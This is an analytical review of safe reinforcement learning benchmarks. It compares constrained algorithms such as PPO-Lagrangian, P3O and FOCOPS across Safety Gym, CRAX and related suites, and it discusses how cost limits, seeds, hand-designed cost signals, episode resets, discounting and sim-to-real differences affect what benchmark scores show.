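Tightening the cost limit reduced the basic update's return by a far larger share on the navigation tasks than on the velocity tasks. Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 cut return by 87% on PointPush1 and 92% on PointButton1, while lowering it from 400 to 25 cut return by at most 8% on any velocity task. The velocity losses were small partly because the basic update made poor use of the looser limit. On Walker2d, a fixed multiplier earned 4,334 at a cost of 410, while the basic update earned 3,400 at 382.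 Spoor and colleagues conclude that the velocity tasks are more restrictive than the navigation tasks because their curves are generally steeper, but slope depends on the units of reward, which differ between tasks.

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every task at two or three limits, chosen from steep and flat parts of the task's curve. For example, they suggest 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, and 50 and 150 for PointButton1. They do not suggest the usual limit of 25 for any task. Most of the suggested limits differ from those at which they compared the updates, so the list is a proposal for later work.

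### Seven constrained methods in 24 environments

Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX to make larger comparisons practical. It runs both the simulation and the training on a GPU, and on three shared tasks its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. They estimate that their full evaluation, which took two weeks, would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

Four of the eight tasks (Goal, Circle, Push and Velocity) are based on Safety-Gymnasium. In the other four, a humanoid moves forward under a low ceiling, a six-legged robot walks with some feet off the ground, a two-legged walker steps around hazards, and a robot arm reaches for a target without crossing unsafe areas. Each task has three difficulty levels. The navigation tasks are harder than the originals, so their scores can't be compared directly. As a check, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on Ant's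 velocity task in both suites and found similar final returns and costs.

The main comparison used ten seeds, a cost limit of 25 and 500 million training steps, 50 times as many as for the 2019 Point and Car agents. The seven constrained methods were PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian, P3O, FOCOPS, CRPO, PPOCost, which subtracts cost from reward with a fixed weight of 1, and PPOSauté, which shows the agent how much of its safety budget remains. A method won an environment if it had the highest return among the methods with an average cost below 25.

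The published averages also make it possible to recount the results with a tolerance of 10%, as in the last two columns.

| Algorithm | Wins (of 24) | Within the limit (of 24) | At most 10% over | Wins with 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 17 | 22 | 7 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 | 23 | 6 |
| CRPO | 3 | 14 | 21 | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 23 | 24 | 1 |
| PPO (no constraint) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
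| PID Lagrangian | 1 | 19 | 24 | 1 |
| PPOCost | 1 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit most often but seldom had the highest return, while P3O and FOCOPS together ranked first in more than half of the environments. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that no method dominates.

Much of the difference in safety between methods comes from the strict cutoff. The top five constrained methods met the cost limit in 14 to 23 environments, but if costs up to 10% over the limit also counted, the range would be 21 to 24. On the easiest level of Goal, FOCOPS had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian (37.2 against 34.3), but PPO-Lagrangian won because its cost of 24.9 was within the limit and FOCOPS's cost of 25.1 was over it.

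Some of the wins are also weak evidence of how well an algorithm handles constraints. Unconstrained PPO won two environments in which its ordinary behaviour already met the cost limit. One of P3O's wins was a return of 0.1 on the hardest walking task, where every other method that met the limit earned about zero.

The top-ranked algorithm also changes when safety during training counts. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far average cost exceeded the limit over entire training runs on level 1 for PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS. P3O had the largest excess on every task except Circle. On the humanoid's velocity task, its average excess was larger than the limit itself, although its final cost was within the limit. P3O also learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. Developers might accept that trade-off in simulation but not when training on a physical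 robot.

Tomilin and colleagues varied the cost limit only for PPO-Lagrangian, using 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to all three, and lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return considerably more than raising it to 35 increased it. The ranking of the other methods is still based on a single limit.

### Ordinary PPO settings can reverse the order

Most work on Lagrangian methods has focused on how to update the multiplier, but in CRAX, ordinary PPO settings affected return much more. The main comparison used defaults that other researchers had tuned for walking tasks without constraints. Tomilin and colleagues then varied one setting at a time on the easiest levels of Goal, Push and Reach, with three seeds. The table shows returns on Push after 300 million steps. Average costs were between 24.2 and 25.9 for every setting.

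| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Learning rate doubled | 51.4 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |
| More random exploration | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |
| PPO clip lowered from 0.3 to 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | not used |

PPO's clip limits how far a single update can change the probability of an action. With the default clip, FOCOPS has the highest return on Push. With a tighter clip, the other three algorithms have returns above 80, while FOCOPS reaches at most 71.2 in a longer sweep of its own settings. In the main comparison, FOCOPS won Push at all three levels, which made up half of its six wins. The sweep covers only the easiest level, but it suggests that the Push wins may be due more to PPO's default settings than to how FOCOPS handles the constraint.

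Tuning also changes how much return the constraint appears to remove, so the gap between two untuned agents is a poor estimate of that loss. In the main comparison, unconstrained PPO earned a return of 64.5 on Push, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 26.6, less than half as much. With a lower clip, PPO-Lagrangian earned more than that PPO agent while keeping its cost at 24.9. A lower clip might also improve PPO, so the constraint may still reduce return.

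Final cost was much less sensitive to tuning. On Goal and Push, PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian and FOCOPS finished no more than about 1.5 above the limit in all but one configuration. The exception, PID Lagrangian with a tenth of its usual proportional gain, finished at 28.3 on Goal. Changing PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier learning rate tenfold left its final cost on Push between 24.9 and 25.2.

### What three seeds can establish

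Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the eight easiest environments to find out how many seeds a comparison needs. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each final score. The interval's half-width averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and shrank slowly beyond that. With three seeds, the intervals overlapped for most of training and did not establish how the methods ranked.

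The number of seeds needed depends on the task. Ten seeds narrowed the interval to about 5% on Goal and Circle, but only to about 30% on Push and two of the walking tasks. A small sample can also look more reliable than it is. On Push and Reach, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

For normally distributed scores, a 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean with three seeds and 0.7 with ten. In the results from Spoor and colleagues, PID's cost on PointGoal1 had a standard deviation of 1.98 at a limit of 25. Three seeds would therefore give an interval of about ±4.9, usually narrow enough to show that an average of 30.84 is over the limit. On PointButton1 the standard deviation was 8.39, so the interval would be about ±21, making it hard to distinguish an algorithm that meets the limit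 from one that incurs nearly double the permitted cost.

More seeds improve the estimate of the average but do not make any single policy safer. PID's average cost on PointButton1 was 24.85, just inside the limit of 25, but with that much variation, nearly half of its runs probably exceeded it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. If the spread stayed the same, the average cost would have to be about 11 for about 95% of runs to stay below 25. At a limit of 10, the basic update earned almost no return on this task, so the safety margin could eliminate nearly all of the return.

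### Which earlier conclusions hold

The best-replicated result is that PPO-Lagrangian finishes close to its cost limit. Ray and colleagues found this with three seeds and a limit of 25. It held in CRAX with new code, harder tasks and ten seeds, and in most of the tests by Spoor and colleagues at limits from 10 to 400. In the 2023 results, however, several PPO-Lagrangian agents were well over the limit, so finishing close to it still depends on the implementation and perhaps on the length of training.

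CRAX adds evidence that PID control helps during training. On every level 1 task where either method exceeded the cost limit, PID Lagrangian exceeded it by less over the whole run than PPO-Lagrangian did. There is less support for the claim that PID also produces a better final policy. The basic update and PID performed almost equally in Spoor and colleagues' comparison, and PPO-Lagrangian met the strict limit more often in CRAX.

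FOCOPS's strengths have changed from one study to the next. In its original paper, it had the highest return on five of six speed-limit tasks, including Humanoid. In CRAX, it did best on navigation and reaching, but on the easiest humanoid velocity task it scored 228 while PPO-Lagrangian scored 2,443. Results also differed considerably between code bases in 2023, so it would be unsafe to claim that FOCOPS generally suits one kind of task.

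Neither new study included CPO or PCPO, so the evidence of CPO's overshoot still comes from the 2019 and 2023 experiments at a limit of 25. How far CPO overshoots other limits remains unknown.

New algorithms are not always tested as broadly as these results suggest they should be. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, introduce ALGD, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. They report competitive rewards and lower costs than PPO-Lagrangian and other baselines on Safety-Gymnasium and velocity tasks. Their main comparison shows one cost limit per task, and the ablations they describe vary parts of the algorithm, such as the number of samples used to choose each denoising step. The results support ALGD at those limits but don't show whether it would keep its lead at stricter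 or looser ones.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, varied the cost limit, drawing a new one for each of 15 trials per test task. They studied agents that adapt to an unfamiliar task from their recent history, without updating the network. Their method, A-Lag, extends an earlier one called Safe AD. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD but exceeded the limit in more episodes (15.8%, compared with 12.3%). On Ant, A-Lag exceeded the limit about half as often as Safe AD, but by about twice as much each time. They used only three seeds, and A-Lag's average cost was lower on all three in just two of the five environments.

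## The criticism that the cost signals are hand-designed

The comparisons so far take the cost signal as given and test which algorithm keeps it under a limit. The signal itself is open to three objections. First, a designer has to foresee every hazard and write it into the cost. Second, a cost of 0 or 1 is the same for a light touch and a crash, and it stays at 0 until contact. Third, a limit on average cost allows events that a real safety rule would forbid.

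### Hazards that the designer leaves out

The alignment problem is how to get an agent to do what its user intends. A reward function that looks correct can still produce harmful behaviour, because the agent pursues the reward as written. A constrained agent also needs a cost function, which a designer can get wrong too. Ray and colleagues discuss the obvious objection that their approach only moves the alignment problem from the reward function to the cost function.

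Hand-written specifications can fail to penalise some unsafe behaviour or accidentally encourage it. Safety Gym contains a small example of each. The designers deliberately left the vase on level 1 of Goal out of the cost, but the published scores would be the same if they had forgotten it. An agent could smash the vase in every episode and still record zero cost. On level 2, the cost is capped at 1 per step, so a robot already inside a hazard can knock vases about without increasing its cost.

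Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with methods that learn from people. If people can teach an agent a reward function, for example by choosing the better of two behaviours, they can teach it a cost function in the same way. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that keeping the two functions separate makes safety requirements easier to learn, easier to carry over to new tasks and more reliably met. They argue that algorithms usually need less data when they can exploit a problem's structure, and that dividing behaviour into things to do and things not to do is a useful structure. For example, a cost for striking a human still applies when a robot switches from assembling widgets to assembling doodads, even though the reward for assembling widgets may no longer help.

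The transfer argument is plausible for hazards, which are equally dangerous in Goal, Button and Push, but it fails for buttons, whose cost depends on which one is lit. A cost learned from people can also have omissions, just as a hand-designed one can. If the people judging the agent's behaviour never notice the vase, the learned cost will probably leave it out.

Ray and colleagues recommended using Safety Gym to study agents that must meet safety requirements nobody has stated explicitly. An experimenter could hide the built-in cost from the agent, train it on human judgements and then use the hidden cost to count its mistakes. They also proposed two transfer tests, one that changes the safety requirements but keeps the task, as happens between levels 1 and 2, and another that changes the task but keeps the requirements. In the second test, the agent might forget how to be safe while it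 learns the new task.

### A cost that is zero until contact

The default cost can be lower for more dangerous behaviour. A robot that crosses a danger area at twice the speed spends half as many steps inside it, so it incurs half the cost. Users of Safety Gym can configure other cost functions, but all the benchmark environments use the default 0/1 cost.

The cost also does not rise as the robot approaches a hazard. Constrained algorithms can in theory make up for this by estimating the future cost of each action. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe step ten steps ahead still counts for about 90% as much as an immediate one. But an algorithm has to learn these estimates from examples of unsafe steps, and a fairly safe agent produces very few. At an average cost of 0.1 per episode, a batch of 30 episodes contains three unsafe steps among 30,000.

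He, Zhao and Liu (2023) examined in *AutoCost* whether the cost function could explain why agents fail to become completely safe. In Safety Gym, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both brought average cost down to a limit of 0.5, but with a limit of zero, both still had violations after training converged. The researchers then tried other limits and cost functions.

| Change | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
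| Limit of −0.1 | Almost no violations, much less reward | Little different from a limit of zero |
| Limit of −1 | No violations, much less reward | Little different from a limit of zero |
| Cost equal to any reduction in distance to the nearest hazard | No violations, poor reward | Almost no violations, good reward |
| Cost of 1 for any step that does not move away from the nearest hazard | No violations, very poor reward | Almost no violations, very poor reward |
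| Cost equal to the change in distance, negative when moving away | Violations remain | Violations remain |

Cost can't fall below zero, so a negative limit is impossible to meet. As He and colleagues explain, such a limit makes CPO optimize only for the constraint at every update, while a Lagrangian method applies much the same penalty as before.

The last cost function in the table fails because its positive and negative values cancel. Over an episode they add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a robot can drive through a hazard and out the other side at no net cost.

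### AutoCost's evolved cost

None of these hand-made costs worked well for both algorithms, so He and colleagues automated the search. Their method adds a second cost to the ordinary one. A very small neural network, with 41 parameters, calculates this extra cost from the lidar readings for dangerous objects. The search has four steps:

1. Create 50 networks with random parameters.
2. Train CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with each network and a cost limit of zero, then measure the average ordinary cost of the two trained agents.
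3. Keep the 10% of networks with the lowest cost. If more than 10% reach zero, keep the ones with the highest reward.
4. Produce the next 50 networks by randomly changing the parameters of the survivors, and repeat.

Each generation required 100 training runs, and the search took 54 hours on a machine with two graphics cards. No network in the first generation led to zero violations, but a growing number did in later generations. He et al. selected the network with the highest reward among those that led to zero violations.

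The search used a single task, in which the Point robot travels to a goal among hazards. The tests added three new tasks for Point (Goal with pillars, and Push with either hazards or pillars) and two new robots, Car and Doggo, on the original task. Each test used five seeds. With the extra cost, both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO converged to zero violations on all four Point tasks and with Car. Without it, neither did on the Point tasks. With Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian converged to zero violations with the extra cost, while CPO earned no meaningful reward with or without it. The abstract's claim of zero violations in all environments is therefore slightly too strong. The extra cost also reduced reward. The paper plots final costs but doesn't tabulate them, so the improvement is hard to quantify.

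A cost that still works with new tasks, obstacles and robots gives some support to the conjecture that costs transfer well, but it does not answer the complaint about omitted hazards. The network received readings only from the sensors that detect dangerous objects, so a person had already decided what was dangerous. The search also scored every network against the built-in cost, so it would not have penalised a network for ignoring a hazard missing from that cost.

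### Whether to blame the algorithm or the signal

A map of the evolved cost shows that it penalises positions next to a hazard, which gives the agent a safety margin. A hand-designed margin three times the usual size also led to zero violations with both algorithms, but with much less reward. The predictor of unsafe states in the 2017 CPO experiments served a similar purpose.

The missing margin seems to matter more than the 0/1 scale. He and colleagues criticise 0/1 costs, but according to their appendix, only the pillars had one. The cost of a hazard was graded:

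c = max(0, R − distance to the hazard), where R is the hazard's radius

Under the graded cost, a robot that clipped the edge of an object incurred less cost than one that drove through the middle, yet the baselines still failed. Both the graded cost and the 0/1 cost are zero everywhere outside the object.

The evolved cost also changed the effect of the cost limit. The network's output passes through a sigmoid function, which is always above zero, so the combined cost could never meet the limit of zero. The limit therefore put constant pressure on the agent to stay away from hazards, much as a negative limit did for CPO.

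These experiments are good evidence that the algorithms alone don't cause the violations, because He and colleagues changed only the signal and the violations disappeared. But they don't rule out the algorithms as a partial cause. CPO reached zero violations with the original signal when the limit was −1, though with much lower reward, and some world-model agents have come close to zero cost without an evolved signal. An agent that can predict where it will be in a few steps needs less of a margin in the cost. The signal alone also can't explain why CPO exceeded the limit of 25 in 2019, since the Lagrangian methods roughly met that limit with the same signal.

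Another way to automate the work is to have a language model write the cost function. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *E2CFD*, gave a model a description of the task, the safety requirement and the original reward and cost code. A person screened the functions it wrote, and the framework scored them in short training runs and combined them in proportion to their scores. The resulting agents entered hazards between 0 and 0.039 times per episode, compared with 0.220 for PPO. This is weak evidence because PPO ignores cost, and the experiments covered a single task, with three seeds and hazards that stayed in the same place in every episode. The framework also adds the generated cost to the reward as a penalty, so it lacks the explicit limit that constrained methods were meant to provide.

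### Rules that hold at every step

A cost limit of 25 is much weaker than a rule that a robot must never hit a person, because the average can stay within the limit even if one episode in 40 is disastrous and the other 39 have no violations. A state-wise constraint can express such a rule, because it has to hold in every state the agent visits. As He and colleagues point out, a cost limit of zero is equivalent. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if there are no violations.

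*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) set this target of zero violations for seven constrained algorithms. Its benchmark has 72 predefined test environments and extends Safety Gym with robots such as a drone and two jointed arms, and with moving hazards that chase the robot. All the algorithms build on TRPO and use networks of the same size, so differences between them should come mainly from how they handle safety. CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods struggled to reach zero violations. GUARD and AutoCost share two authors, so their findings are not fully independent, but GUARD covers a much wider range of tasks.

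Two of the algorithms in GUARD check each action before the robot carries it out. Safety Layer uses a learned linear model to predict the cost of the next step. If the predicted cost is over the limit, it switches to the closest action whose predicted cost is within the limit. For example, if the agent chooses a throttle of 1, the predicted cost is 0.4 over the limit and each unit of throttle adds 0.8 to the predicted cost, Safety Layer reduces the throttle to 0.5. Unrolling Safety Layer estimates longer-term cost and adjusts the action in small steps.

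How well this works depends on the robot. Safety Layer's linear model was effective for the drone and the three-jointed arm but inaccurate for the four-legged Ant, whose costs rose significantly. This may be why the paper reaches two different conclusions. Zhao and colleagues write in their overview that action-checking methods can reduce cost better than CPO, PCPO and Lagrangian methods, but in a closer comparison on four test environments they rank last for safety. Both action-checking methods also trained without any constraint for the first third of each run to collect data for their safety models, and unsafe steps during that period would matter on a physical robot.

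### A separate multiplier for every state

A Lagrangian method can also handle state-wise constraints by using a different multiplier in each state. A single λ puts the same weight on cost everywhere, which may make the agent too cautious on open floor and not cautious enough beside a hazard. Since there are infinitely many states, a neural network has to calculate the multiplier λ(s) from the state s. GUARD includes one such method, Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), which earned more reward than the ordinary Lagrangian method but often incurred more cost, particularly with the Swimmer and Ant robots.

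Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that networks that output a multiplier λ for each state are hard to train. Even a single multiplier lags behind the agent's behaviour, which is the problem PID control was meant to fix. In a network, raising λ for one state also changes it for similar states, including safe ones near a hazard. When the agent starts visiting other states, training on them may also overwrite what the network learned about which earlier states were dangerous.

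Their method uses F(s), the discounted cost that the agent will incur from state s onwards. F(s) is zero only if the agent never does anything unsafe again. The weight on cost in state s is

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

where ρ sets how strongly the weight responds to the current violation. After each policy update, the algorithm trains the network to output this weight as its new λ(s). Suppose that beside a hazard λ(s) = 1, F(s) = 0.5 and ρ = 2. The weight is immediately 2, and 2 becomes the network's next target. On open floor, where λ(s) and F(s) are both zero, the weight stays at zero. The term ρF(s) acts like the proportional term in PID control, but separately for each state.

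Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including Goal, Button, Circle and velocity tasks, with five seeds. They built it and the other Lagrangian methods in the comparison on SAC. The new method had the best overall combination of return and cost, and it trained more steadily than the earlier multiplier network. When they replaced the new way of training the network with the usual gradient update, the swings in training became larger again. The overall scores rescale each task's results to the range covered by the compared methods, so they show which method did better but not how many violations remained.

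The trained multipliers also bear on the complaint that a cost gives no warning. On the Goal task, the multipliers rose with the robot's speed in the area around each hazard, where a fast robot would no longer have room to brake. The network learned this margin from estimates of future cost, whereas AutoCost had to search for one. Better algorithms can therefore at least partly overcome the lack of a margin in the cost signal.

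In practice, however, the constraint allows some unsafe states. To keep the agent from becoming too cautious, Zhang and colleagues let F(s) be as high as 0.1 by default. With their discount factor of 0.99, this permits a 10% chance of one immediate unsafe step, or a certain unsafe step 230 steps later. Their proof that the method finds the best safe policy also assumes that reward is a concave function of the policy, that cost is a convex one, and that the networks fit their targets exactly. These assumptions are not realistic for a neural-network policy in these tasks.

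### Comparability as a defence

The best defence of a simple, visible cost is that it makes algorithms comparable. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym partly because earlier papers used different environments and evaluation procedures. With a fixed public cost, anyone can check whether an agent met the limit, and nobody can blame a failure on errors in a learned cost.

This is a good answer to the complaint about omitted hazards if the aim is to find out which algorithm best enforces a given rule, but it doesn't address whether people can write the right rule. Research on that question also needs a trusted count of violations, which the built-in cost can provide.

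Comparability is a weaker defence of the 0/1 cost scale, because a benchmark could record the force of a collision just as publicly, and Safety Gym already allows other cost functions. The lack of a margin is easier to defend, since only the cost used for scoring has to be the same for everyone. Researchers can train agents on any other signal, provided they also give it to the baselines. Otherwise readers can't tell whether an improvement comes from the algorithm or the signal.

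Researchers could use the same 0/1 signal to report the share of episodes with any violation, which would be as easy to compare across papers as an average. The need for comparable results therefore does not justify limiting only the average cost.

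## The criticism of short episodes, and the step to real robots

Even a complete cost signal covers only what happens before the next reset. In the usual navigation tasks, the environment resets after 1,000 steps, whereas a working robot has to keep operating amid any damage it has done. The suites are also simulations, so a good score alone is limited evidence of how an algorithm would perform on a physical robot.

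### What a reset removes

The reset function in *engine.py*, the file that defines Safety Gym's environments, discards the old layout, places every object again and checks that the starting cost is zero. A robot that finished one episode inside a hazard therefore starts the next one outside it, among undamaged vases.

Even within an episode, damage soon stops adding to the cost. By default, the robot incurs a cost while it touches a vase and while the vase is moving, but none for how far the vase has moved or for where it comes to rest. A robot that quickly knocks ten vases out of place could therefore finish with a lower cost than one that leans gently on a single vase for 30 steps.

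The benchmarks also leave out wear that builds up across episodes. Suppose a real robot's bumper fails after 1,000 steps of contact. An agent that averages 25 contact steps per episode would meet the usual limit but still need a new bumper every 40 episodes.

No new danger appears late in an episode. Hazards, vases and pillars are on the floor from the first step, and the gremlins move in small circles, with a default radius of 0.3 in an area four units across. New targets appear, but the code keeps them clear of other objects. The tasks therefore don't test how an agent would react if a person walked into a room that had been empty all day.

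Resets are automatic in simulation, but they would also take a lot of labour with a real robot. In 2019, each Point or Car agent trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and Doggo's runs were ten times as long. If someone needed two minutes to rearrange a real room after each episode, the resets alone would take about 333 hours for a Point or Car agent.

Resets are useful in a benchmark because separate episodes with new layouts give a cleaner estimate of average cost and keep one early accident from determining the result of a whole run. But that estimate applies to a robot that is reset after every episode.

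### Which violations end an episode

In the navigation tasks, apparently no episode ends because of a safety violation, so a robot can hit a pillar at full speed and continue to its next target. By default, Safety Gym's *engine.py* ends an episode after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the program can't find room for a new target. Its settings include no option to stop after a violation. This agrees with the fixed episode length in the 2019 experiments. The *Goal* page for Safety-Gymnasium, the newer suite, lists exceeding 1,000 steps as the only way for an episode to end.

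This makes a limit of 25 hard to apply where one error ends the trial. If unsafe steps occurred independently at the permitted rate of 2.5%, the first would come after 40 steps on average, and the chance of finishing 1,000 steps without one would be about one in 100 billion. In practice, unsafe steps cluster, because a robot that crosses a hazard is unsafe for several steps in a row. If each crossing took 25 steps and crossings happened at random, once per episode on average, about 37% of episodes would have no unsafe steps, so most trials would still end in failure.

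Some simulators end the episode at a collision. In Metadriverse's *Termination Conditions*, the configuration for a robot called coco does this when contact force exceeds a threshold. If such a collision had a cost of 1 and nothing else did, the average cost per episode would be the probability of a crash, which is much easier to interpret than 25 unsafe steps. But ending the episode also prevents any later cost, so an agent that would otherwise incur a lot of cost might do better by crashing early, unless the crash had a large enough penalty.

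Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks may have a related problem. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, they use robots from Gymnasium, a standard library of reinforcement-learning environments maintained by the Farama Foundation. The foundation's documentation for the one-legged hopper describes a default setting that ends the episode when the robot is "unhealthy", which would normally include a fall. The velocity cost, however, depends only on speed. If the velocity tasks keep this default, a fall adds no cost and, by ending the episode, prevents any further cost from speeding. A hopper that broke the speed limit at every step and fell over after 20 steps would have a cost of 20 and count as safe, and only its low return would indicate a problem.

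### Undiscounted scores and discounted learning

The published scores weight every unsafe step in an episode equally, but the algorithms usually discount later ones. Ji and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in the 2023 comparison, so an unsafe step 100 steps ahead has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and one 500 steps ahead has a weight of about 0.007.

The consequences depend on where the discount enters. Safety-Gymnasium's formal definition discounts the constraint itself, counting from the start of the episode. For a steadily unsafe agent, a limit of 2.5 on this discounted cost matches the usual 25, but with other patterns the two measures can disagree completely:

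| Unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode | Episode cost (limit 25) | Discounted cost (limit 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| The first 3 | 3 | 2.97 |
| One in every 40, evenly spread | 25 | 2.5 |
| The first 25 | 25 | 22.2 |
| The last 25 | 25 | 0.001 |
| The last 500 | 500 | 0.65 |

An agent that was unsafe for the entire second half of an episode would easily meet the discounted limit, although its episode cost would be 20 times the permitted amount. Three unsafe steps at the very start would be enough to exceed the discounted limit.

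PPO-Lagrangian avoids this failure if it updates λ as the SafePO documentation describes, by comparing the undiscounted episode cost with the limit. Late violations then raise λ as much as early ones. Discounting still affects the cost advantage, which determines how strongly training discourages each action, but it is measured from the action rather than from the start of the episode. A collision at step 900 therefore counts heavily against the robot's action at step 890 but hardly at all against its action at step 400.

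Suppose an action earns one unit of reward immediately but leads to 50 unsafe steps that begin 500 steps later. If all steps counted equally, any λ above 0.02 would make the action a bad choice. With a discount factor of 0.99, those 50 steps have a total cost of only 0.26, so λ would have to be above 3.8. λ may rise that far, since it keeps increasing while episode cost is over the limit. But a λ almost 200 times higher also applies to every nearby hazard, so the agent could become far too cautious about immediate risks before it learned to avoid the distant one.

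Generalised advantage estimation, which blends observed and predicted costs, makes it even harder to learn from distant costs. At the common setting of 0.95, an observed cost 50 steps ahead has a direct weight of less than 5%. Beyond 50 steps, the algorithm depends almost entirely on its prediction of future cost.

CPO needs more care because it puts the current excess cost and the predicted change in cost into one inequality. An agent with a steady episode cost of 35 is ten over the limit without the discount, but one over with it. If a program discounted only the predicted change, the CPO update would have to remove ten times as much cost as it should, and often no feasible step would exist. If a program compared the discounted cost with 25, an agent could satisfy the constraint while being unsafe in a quarter of all steps, or 250 per episode.

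That last error would produce an overshoot, but it is unlikely to explain CPO's results in 2019. Ray and colleagues state an undiscounted objective and give no discount factor, so their paper alone doesn't show how the program combined the two. But their learning curves show unconstrained agents with costs below 250 in most environments. A limit that allowed 250 unsafe steps would have had no effect there, and CPO would have behaved like TRPO, whereas its excess cost was only about half of TRPO's.

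The time limit causes another discrepancy. An episode stops after 1,000 steps, but the robot could have gone on and hit something at step 1,001. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains that an algorithm should still count predicted future reward when the time limit cuts an episode off, and leave it out only when the episode has truly ended. The same reasoning applies to cost. If an agent is unsafe in 2.5% of steps, its discounted future cost is always about 2.5. A program that treats the time limit as a true end would train its predictor on a future cost of about 1.6 with 100 steps to go, and zero after the last step. By default, Safety Gym's observations don't include the time left, so the predictor can't distinguish these steps from earlier ones and averages over them. Over a whole episode, this would lower its estimates by about 10%.

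Safety Gym used one flag to mark the end of an episode, whereas Safety-Gymnasium marks a time limit separately. Before Gymnasium itself moved to two flags, its developers considered keeping one and attaching extra information. The main objection, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, was that old programs would have kept running without errors while ignoring the new information.

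A discount factor of 0.99 probably works fairly well for the suites' own tasks. With the default rewards in *engine.py*, reaching a target earns 1 plus the distance covered, so the returns of up to about 25 on PointGoal1 imply roughly ten targets per episode, or one every 100 steps. Most hazards matter only while the robot is near them, and few actions can have consequences 500 steps later. A good score is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which a choice causes harm much later. A discount factor of 0.999 would raise the weight of a cost 500 steps ahead to 0.61, but the estimates would include noise from many more steps.

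### Disturbances and changed dynamics

A policy can also fail because the real machine differs from the simulated one. Safety Gym changes the layout in every episode, but not the robot. Settings in *engine.py* can add noise to the robot's actions and randomize the number of physics steps per action, but both are off by default, and there is no setting for sensor noise. The default lidar calculates its readings from the positions of objects, without tracing rays, so a pillar doesn't hide the hazard behind it.

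*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets users test such differences directly. It has three simulated systems: a pole balanced on a cart, a quadrotor drone that moves only up and down, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Users can change masses and lengths, add noise or sudden shocks to the controls and measurements, and apply outside forces such as wind. The suite's constraints are state-wise, meaning they must hold at every step.

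The comparison covered both reinforcement learning and controllers that calculate actions from a model of the system. One such controller, GP-MPC, plans ahead with a model and uses data to correct the model's errors. Yuan and colleagues gave it a model with badly overestimated parameters, but on the cart-pole task it still needed far less training data to minimise violations than PPO with a safety layer. After training, the two had similar numbers of violations, while plain PPO had more than GP-MPC. In a drone task, the constraints were deliberately narrower than the path the drone had to follow, so it could not follow the whole path and meet them. GP-MPC gave up some tracking accuracy to meet the constraints, while PPO with a safety layer struggled to balance tracking accuracy with meeting the constraints.

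The robustness tests changed the length of the pole or added random noise to the force on the cart, then measured how well each trained controller kept the pole stable. PPO trained with poles of varying length performed better than ordinary PPO. RAP, a method that trains against an adversary disturbing the controls, performed well with noise on the controls but less well with a different pole. Controllers with a model seemed less affected by the change in length than model-free reinforcement learning, even when the model was inexact. They had no clear advantage under noise, and GP-MPC may have performed worse because it updated its actions less often.

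RAP's results are a reason not to treat Safety Gym's random layouts as a general test of robustness. An agent trained on thousands of layouts has practised handling new layouts, but not worn tyres or a heavier load. A Lagrangian agent could be especially vulnerable, because its training lets cost rise to the limit whenever that earns more reward. If its average cost is 24.9, a slightly slipperier floor that adds one unsafe step per episode would put it over the limit.

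The safe-control-gym comparison included neither CPO nor a Lagrangian method, so it can't show which constrained algorithm would degrade least under such changes. Its results also depend on tuning, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a University of Toronto thesis based on the same suite, treats constraint satisfaction, robustness and transfer as three separate measures of safety. The standard Safety Gym scores measure only constraint satisfaction.

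### From a benchmark score to a physical robot

Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, but "not exact simulations of" them. They also warn that the way actions control the robots comes partly from hand-tuning and simulator defaults and may not be optimal. Methods that correct individual actions can be sensitive to this choice, so they might perform differently under another control scheme.

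Safety Gym's creators expected developers to train some systems directly in the real world, instead of following the common practice of training a policy in a simulator and then loading it onto a robot. In that case, no Safety Gym policy has to drive a real vehicle, but the findings about which algorithms learn safely have to hold outside the simulator.

This is a reasonable answer to complaints about simplified physics, but it makes behaviour during training much more important. Few developers could accept the 250,000 unsafe steps of a Point or Car run that exactly meets its target. The *Safe Velocity* documentation claims more broadly that its tasks have significant implications for robotics, autonomous vehicles and industrial automation. Speed limits matter in all three, but a simulated hopper that obeys one is little evidence that a car trained with the same algorithm would.

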